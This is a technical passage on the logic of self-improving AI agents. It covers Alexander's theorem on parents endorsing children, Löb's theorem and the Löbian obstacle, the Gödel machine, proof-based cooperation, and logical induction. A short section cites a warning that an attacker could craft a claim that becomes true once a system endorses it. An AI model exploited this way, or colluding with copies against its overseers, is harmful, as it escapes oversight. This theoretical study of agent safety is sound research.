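One of Alexander's examples shows that even a full report may not be enough. Suppose agent A learns that agent B's mathematics professor told B that ε₀ is an ordinal, and that B trusts the professor. Agent A can conclude that B knows a certain program to be a notation, but it can't conclude that the program *is* a notation unless it trusts B. In the same way, a parent that knew its child to be truthful when it wrote the child may no longer know this, because the child's truthfulness now depends on its teachers.

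A different problem is that a faster child can outperform its parent and still have a lower level. For example, a parent might take a million years to recognise a notation for ω, and until then recognise only a handful of finite ones. Its child might recognise a thousand new finite notations every second but never one for ω. The child's level is then ω and the parent's is at least ω + 1, yet the child would do better on any test that lasted less than a million years.

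### Drawing the conclusion

The theorem assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, but Alexander's proof uses very little of this assumption. The parent only has to make a few short inferences about the program that lists the child's notations, and it could make them even if it missed most of the consequences of its other knowledge.

The proof requires only that the child is truthful, so it would apply even to a child that drew no conclusions and just listed unconnected truths. The proof also does not use the assumption that the parent is computable. If a parent could know the answer to every halting problem, it would still have to exceed any child it endorsed.

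A real parent might know the premises but never combine them. The theorem would then not hold for that parent, and the child could have the higher level. But the child's advantage would be weak, since anybody could reverse it by pointing out the missing steps to the parent.

### Agents that cannot talk about ordinals

The agents also need a symbol for "is an ordinal notation". The definition of an ordinal notation refers to the *smallest* set of programs that obeys a certain rule, so an agent must be able to think about sets of programs in general to understand it. No formula of ordinary arithmetic expresses this definition. Alexander assumes that a generally intelligent machine would understand such definitions. Logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories, which seem to contradict Alexander's corollary that every line of endorsement must end. In a footnote to the 2020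 paper, Alexander cites constructions by Saul Kripke and Albert Visser and replies that they work only for weaker languages.

In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander studies theories instead of agents, both with and without the symbol. In his families of true theories, each theory states that those below it are true. Because of the self-knowledge limit, these families come in two kinds. In one kind, each theory gives the codes of all the theories, including its own, but does not assert its own truth. In the other, each theory asserts its own truth but gives only the codes of those below it, though it can state that every theory in the family has *some* code.

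The family with all the codes is easier to construct. The recursion theorem provides a single program that lists what every theory in the family proves, labelled by theory, even though the theories' axioms contain that program's own number. The proof that the theories are true works upwards through the ordering. A theory with nothing below it has no axioms asserting that any theory is true, and the axioms it does have are true. Once all the theories below a given theory are true, its axioms asserting their truth are true as well.

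This proof fails at the first step for the other family, because even the lowest theory includes the statement that it is true, which we could confirm only if we already knew the theory was true. Alexander avoids this circularity by extending Carlson's method for one agent, which uses ordinals to number the stages of knowledge, to many theories.

A theory can state in the usual way that the theories below it are closed under deduction, meaning that if they prove "if φ then ψ" and also prove φ, they prove ψ. An odd side effect of Alexander's method is that a theory can make only a modified statement about a theory above it, in which the conclusion is that the higher theory proves "ψ and φ" instead of ψ. Alexander leaves open how far the permitted statements could be strengthened.

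The endless lines of endorsement that exist without the symbol for notations also come in both kinds, so in some of them each theory asserts its own truth too. If all the theories in such a line had the symbol and the basic axioms about notations, and each endorsed the next on this subject as well, then by the corollary at least one of them would be false. The objection about language is therefore correct only for agents that can reason about nothing except numbers and one another.

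### Making a better child without vouching for it

The hardest condition to meet is that the parent knows its child is truthful. Suppose a parent knows arithmetic and totally endorses its child, and the child lists a sentence φ about numbers or notations. The child's program lists φ after finitely many steps, so the parent can prove that it does. Since the parent knows that the child is truthful, it concludes φ. The parent therefore knows every sentence about numbers or notations that the child will ever know.

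A parent therefore cannot endorse a child that knows some truth about numbers or notations that the parent will never know, but it may still be able to write such a child.

#### A child that proves more at the same level

Suppose the parent lists the theorems of T, a true theory about numbers and ordinal notations that contains Peano arithmetic. The parent prints a child with T's axioms and one more, "T is consistent". In arithmetic, this axiom states that the parent's program never lists 0 = 1. The parent can write it because, by the recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own code.

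By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove the new axiom, so the child proves everything the parent does and at least one further truth. The child can have its own child in the same way, and the line can continue forever, with each member proving more than the one before.

The ordinal level does not rise along this line, provided that the parent can prove facts about all notations by induction. Suppose the child uses its extra axiom to prove that some program N is a notation. The parent does not have the axiom, but it can write a cautious version of N. This version does what N does, except that it also goes through T's list step by step and stops if 0 = 1 appears. Every program it prints is cautious in the same way, and continues the check from the step its printer had reached. The parent can then consider two cases:

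- If 0 = 1 never appears, T is consistent, so N is a notation. The cautious version differs from N only by checks that never stop it, so it is a notation too.
- If 0 = 1 appears at step s, all printing stops there. The programs are nested at most s deep, so the cautious version is a notation for some finite ordinal.

Either way the cautious version is a notation, and the parent knows this without knowing which case holds. Since T is in fact consistent, the cautious version stands for the same ordinal as N. The parent has therefore reached every ordinal that its child can reach. Alexander's papers do not contain this argument, but it agrees with the fact that adding true arithmetical axioms to a theory does not change its proof-theoretic ordinal.

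#### A child at a higher level

To raise the level, the parent can add an axiom about notations instead. Suppose the parent is a truthful agent with program e. Let P be the program that runs e and prints n whenever e lists O(n), so that P outputs exactly the notations the parent recognises. By the recursion theorem, the parent's program can write out P even if the parent does not know that e is its own code. It then prints a child that lists:

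- every sentence about numbers and notations that the parent lists
- the new axiom O(P), which states that P is a notation
- everything that follows from these.

The child leaves out sentences that contain K, because they may be true of the parent but false of the child. For example, the parent may know "I know O(P) if and only if program e lists O(P)". The child lists O(P) but program e does not, so this sentence would be false of the child.

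The child is truthful. Since the parent is truthful, P outputs only notations, so P is itself a notation and the new axiom is true. P stands for the parent's level, which is the least ordinal above all those whose notations the parent recognises. The child recognises P, so its level is higher than the parent's. If the parent has level ω, the child's level is at least ω + 1.

However, the parent cannot know that the child is truthful. If it did, it could observe that the child lists O(P) and conclude O(P). Then P would output P, which no notation does, so the parent would have listed a falsehood. Alexander does not discuss this construction, though it uses only his definitions and the recursion theorem.

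If the parent knows the axiom about notations, it can prove that such a child is right about numbers and notations provided that program e is. An outside observer who knows that the parent is truthful can therefore trust the child as well. If the child knows that everything a notation outputs is also a notation, it can deduce from O(P) that the parent is right about every notation the parent recognises.

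The child can repeat the process, and so can its own child. This produces an endless line of truthful agents, each with a higher level than its parent. Each agent is the sole creator of the next and could read its code. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Alexander asks whether a generally intelligent machine can create a more intelligent one and answers, "Not without outside help". That is right only if the parent has to know that its child is truthful, a condition the theorem includes but the answer does not mention.

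### Earlier machines that improve on themselves

*From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann's self-reproducing machines could already have offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. The logician John Myhill took up the subject in "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964), which Arthur Burks reprinted in *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970).

In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case describes Myhill's paper as apparently the first published account to connect computability theory with self-reproducing automata. Myhill's paper considers variations on exact copying, such as machines that build mirror images of themselves. It also considers machines that produce a better automatic theorem prover in each generation, deterministically and without random mutation. Myhill did not use a recursion theorem.

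Case does not explain in what sense each prover is better. A sequence of theories would fit the description if each added the consistency of the one before, or if each added axioms about notations. In either case, the result as Case reports it is about what a machine can build, and the machine need not know that its successor proves only truths.

Case extended this work in 1974 by proving that for any number of machines there is a ring in which each machine builds the next and the last builds the first. He compared the ring of two to the jellyfish *Aurelia*, whose generations alternate between an anchored polyp and a free-swimming medusa. If all the machines in such a ring are truthful agents that know the axiom about notations, they cannot all endorse their children, because each child's level would then be lower than its parent's all the way around the ring, which is impossible. If their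 levels differ, at least one machine builds a child with a higher level than its own.

Case also constructed lines of machines that stop after any chosen number of generations. Endorsement along a line must end because the levels fall, but these lines end even though every machine in them has the same computing abilities. Case suggests engineering organisms for pest control in this way, so that they would die out if they became pests themselves.

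### The argument against an intelligence explosion

Alexander's 2019 argument against an intelligence explosion assumes that a designer knows its product is truthful. He argued that a machine that wants its product to be highly intelligent should design it to believe no mathematical falsehoods. He wrote that his results seem to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an explosion, though near the end he mentioned collaboration between designers as an exception.

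By 2020 Alexander had made the exception, joint authorship, his main subject. He wrote that the results might suggest scepticism about an explosion "at first glance", but called joint authorship a loophole. He concluded that machines must sometimes collaborate to keep reproducing. He also pointed out that the theorem covers a machine that rewrites itself, if we treat the machine before the change as the parent and the machine afterwards as the child. If the machine knew its new version's code in advance, and knew that the new version was truthful, switching to it would lower the machine's level.

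Both papers try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by questioning the assumption that the parent knows the child's code. The assumption that the parent knows its child to be truthful is more doubtful. A parent can design a machine to believe only truths without knowing that it has succeeded. For example, the parent of the child with the axiom O(P) builds it alone, makes it truthful and gives it a higher level, but can never know that it is truthful. The theorem rules out an endless series of machines in which each one, working alone, is certain that its successor is truthful. An intelligence explosion could happen without that certainty, so the theorem does not rule one out, even when intelligence is measured by ordinal level.

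Existing self-improving systems also do not know that everything their successors will ever assert is true. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues reviewed systems built on language models and found that they accept changes to themselves on the basis of tests or statistical estimates. STOP rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that score well on external benchmarks. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a modified agent's whole line of descendants is likely to perform. A good score may justify some confidence in a successor, but it does not give the parent this knowledge, so Alexander's theorem sets no limit on these systems. Many of them stop improving after a few rounds, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to other causes, mainly unreliable self-evaluation. The theorem is more relevant to designs in which a machine must prove something about a successor before accepting it, such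 as Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine.

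## Agents that must prove a successor sound before creating it

Alexander's theorem does not apply to a parent that creates a child it cannot vouch for, but a stricter rule of action would forbid creating such a child. Under this rule, an agent may act only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and creating a successor counts as an action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted each agent to be able to approve a successor that follows the same rule, so that the design could repeat, or "tile", from one agent to the next. In the simplest version of this design, an agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

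### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple model in which an agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action, together with a proof in a fixed theory T that the action's expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent never does worse than its default, however bad the suggester is.

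Now let the proposed action be the creation of a successor with the same design and the same theory. The agent cannot work out in advance what the successor will do, because the successor will observe things that the agent has not, and may be more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat reliable reasoning about such successors as a problem in its own right. The agent therefore has to argue from the successor's design:

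1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof in T that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. For step 2, T must prove "if T proves φ, then φ", written □φ → φ, for every φ of the form "action a is good enough". This has the same form as K(φ) → φ, which an agent knows if it knows that it is truthful.

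*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* points out that proving a successor sound is harder than justifying a single action, because the agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. The agent can avoid this difficulty by letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, and checking each proof as it arrives. An exact copy can safely serve as such an assistant, but the agent cannot leave it to act by itself.

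### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T cannot supply step 2:

> **Löb's theorem.** Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about such theories:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can verify the proof.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

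Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

1. T can reason that if it proves L, it also proves □L → φ, since the two are equivalent. By the third fact, it proves □L as well, and so it proves φ. Therefore T proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
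4. By the first fact, T proves □L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes.

Conversely, if T proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ. So T proves □φ → φ for exactly those φ that it already proves. To approve its successor by the argument above, the agent would therefore already need a proof, for each action open to the successor, that the action is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, that would make the default the worst possible policy. Normally no such proof exists, so the agent must reject the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Matching the successor's text to the agent's own does not help, because the knowledge the agent lacks is about T.

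*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle once agents can form self-referential sentences, and it proposes two weaker logics that avoid it. Weakening the logic is an option when we can choose the axioms for "knows" or "believes". But the three facts about □ are provable for any ordinary theory that contains arithmetic, so an agent that relies on proofs in such a theory cannot drop them.

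### Five successors and no more

An agent can trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T_0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T_1 be T_0 plus the axiom "if T_0 proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ. Let T_2 be T_1 plus the same axioms about T_1, and so on up to T_5.

An agent that reasons in T_5 can approve a successor that reasons in T_4, because T_5 contains the axioms needed for step 2. That successor can approve one that reasons in T_3, and so on down to T_0. The agent that reasons in T_0 has no axioms with which to justify trusting T_0, so the argument fails after five steps. It could still approve a successor that reasons in a theory weaker than ZFC, such as Peano arithmetic, but the theories would keep getting weaker. The six programs may be identical except for the list of axioms they use to check proofs. Fallenstein and Soares give the same example starting from T_7, which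 allows seven rewrites, and do not find it satisfactory.

A line of successors that starts from a theory T_ω containing the axioms of every T_n is longer but still finite, for the same reason that every descending sequence of ordinals from ω is finite.

This resembles the descent in Alexander's theorem, but here the agents' theories get weaker, because a rule restricts how the agents may act. A parent in Alexander's setting can print any child and loses only the ability to endorse it. An agent with T_5 could also print another agent with T_5, which would be exactly as reliable as itself, but its rule forbids this because the agent cannot prove that the copy is reliable.

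### Unlimited trust and the button that nobody presses

A theory T can contain □φ → φ about itself for every φ, but by Löb's theorem it then proves everything, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

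An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument because it cannot trust its later self's proofs, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press the button. The same inability that stops the agent from approving a harmless copy also keeps it from procrastinating.

In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an online discussion, one participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously because it depends on an infinite decision problem. A deadline would make the informal argument valid, since the last agent could not pass the task on. But an agent that uses the inconsistent theory could prove that any action was good, even with a deadline.

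Another idea is to give each agent in an endless line a different theory, one that lets it trust the next agent's theory. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the 2013 draft contains two such constructions in which no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* that complete trust of this kind has a drawback. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, all of them have only *nonstandard models*, which are number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2, .... Some of their theorems are therefore false of the ordinary numbers.

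The button example shows why, at least when a program can generate the series. Suppose that agent n presses the button unless T_{n+1} proves that some later agent will. T_n can then prove that agent n or a later one will press it: if agent n does not, T_{n+1} proves that a later agent will, and T_n trusts T_{n+1}. The same holds for every n, so T_{n+1} proves that an agent after n will press the button, and agent n does not press it. No agent presses it, and every theory in the series has proved a falsehood. Therefore, no program can generate the infinite lines of true theories that Alexander showed to exist.

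An agent can avoid this problem by trusting its successor only on certain kinds of sentences. Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each proves that the next is correct about sentences of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check ψ(ℓ) for each ℓ. This form can express "at no time does the machine destroy the world" but not "somebody will eventually press the button".

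Fallenstein and Soares show that some comparisons of expected utility also fit, provided that later rewards are discounted and their total has a finite limit. An agent can then prove that one plan is at least as good as another by proving that, for all numbers s and t, the first plan's earnings over s steps, plus the most that could still follow, are at least the second plan's earnings over t steps. If the rewards and discounts are computable fractions, a program can check this for any given s and t. Such an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely, but it can never approve an exact copy of itself. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, so each successor needs a different theory.

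### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that compares a rewrite of itself with its own future without that rewrite, instead of with a fixed default. Its program contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the goal, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. They describe that code using the same technique as a quine.

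The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search (the *target theorem*). When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in the sense that switching is better than waiting for an alternative. The target theorem accounts for every rewrite the machine might find later, because those rewrites are part of continuing to search.

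The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms will accept only true theorems, or that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. It cannot prove the second claim because it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might by luck approve the best possible rewrite.

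Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and replies that humans could not do much without a proof either. His reply is not quite right in this case, because a person who believes the axioms can see that a successor using them is safe, even though a machine limited to those axioms cannot prove it.

An exact copy does not satisfy Schmidhuber's original target theorem, because it is no better than the machine it replaces. His relaxed version requires only that the new program be no worse. If switching took no time and left the machine in the same state, both sides of the comparison would describe the same future, and the proof would be trivial. The machine could then approve its copy without knowing that either is reliable, because the machine itself would have made any mistake the copy makes.

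This shortcut works only if the two futures match. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile. But a faster searcher may find different rewrites, and then the proof has to cover those too.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their self-simulating programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine in the rewrites they make, so its optimality guarantee also applies to them, under the same assumption of consistency.

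### Copies that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help exact copies cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot(k), a program that reads its opponent's code and searches, up to a limit set by k, for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

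DupocBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself if k is large enough, even though each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let φ be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of φ exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so φ is true. The theory in which they search proves this, which is a version of □φ → φ for proofs of limited length. A corresponding version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, then gives a proof of φ for every large enough k, and both programs find it. *Math for AI safety* describes the same result for a similar program called FairBot.

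Here a proof makes its own conclusion true, because the programs act on the proof. The method lets an agent predict one thing that its copy will do. It gives the agent no general reason to trust the copy's proofs, because proving that an action is good does not make it good.

The same mechanism can be a weakness. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns that an attacker could construct a risky claim that becomes true if a system endorses it. A system that can prove "if I endorse this, it is true" will endorse the claim.

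### Trusting one's later probabilities

An agent that never claims certainty can trust itself a good deal. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a *logical inductor*, a program that gives mathematical sentences new probabilities every day while another program slowly lists theorems. We can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A logical inductor must set these prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

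*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by some of the same researchers, explains why the market's prices for an easily generated series of theorems must approach one dollar, often long before the proofs appear. If the market kept underpricing the theorems, a trader could profit by buying shares and waiting for the proofs. A logical inductor also learns to expect no contradiction from its underlying theory within any computable time limit, provided the theory is consistent.

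The inductor can refer to itself by its source code, and it learns its own current probabilities with an error that shrinks towards zero. It can also handle self-referential sentences, such as "today I give this sentence a probability below 80 per cent". Assigning a probability below 80 per cent would make this sentence true, and assigning any other would make it false. Over a series of such sentences, the inductor's probabilities converge on 80 per cent.

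Under the theorem about self-trust, an inductor that learns it will later give φ more than 80 per cent will, in the long run, give φ at least about 80 per cent now, provided that the information is slightly blurred. Blurring means that a later probability just above 80 per cent counts only partly towards being "above 80 per cent". Without it, the rule fails for the sentence "I will later give this sentence less than 80 per cent", because an inductor that learns the later probability is above 80 per cent can conclude that the sentence is false.

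Such an inductor can trust an exact copy in the same sense, because a copy that runs the same code on the same list of theorems assigns the same probabilities on the same day. If the copy has run longer and become confident of φ, an inductor that learns this can raise its own probability of φ without waiting to reach φ itself.

This does not contradict the self-knowledge limit, because the inductor never assigns certainty to its own reliability. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and its probabilities on any particular day may be bad. The known algorithm is also inefficient and does not make decisions. Using probabilities does not remove every problem of self-trust either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost its original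 form.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with a comparison of expected utilities. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They apply this definition to *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the response the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

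In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour from the start. The proof is easy, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

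In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, which can lead copies to a worse outcome. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it knows that this is the second choice, it may pick red because it believes it picked red the first time. If it can't tell the two situations apart, the same decision applies to both, so it picks green.

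Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that this second kind of agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that a modification can change only one later response and that coordination problems like the one with the buttons do not arise. They also assume that the agent values its later choice, which it cannot yet predict, at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results mathematical sketches, and they have not yet found a satisfactory way to combine them with logical induction.

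If the assumptions hold, no permitted change looks better to the agent, by its own estimates, than being succeeded by an exact copy. The same could be true of an agent with foolish beliefs and a copy that shared them. The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a modification can look at most ε better than no modification. To eliminate this apparent advantage, the agent has to learn to make the error arbitrarily small for every possible modification at once, and the note does not guarantee that it can.
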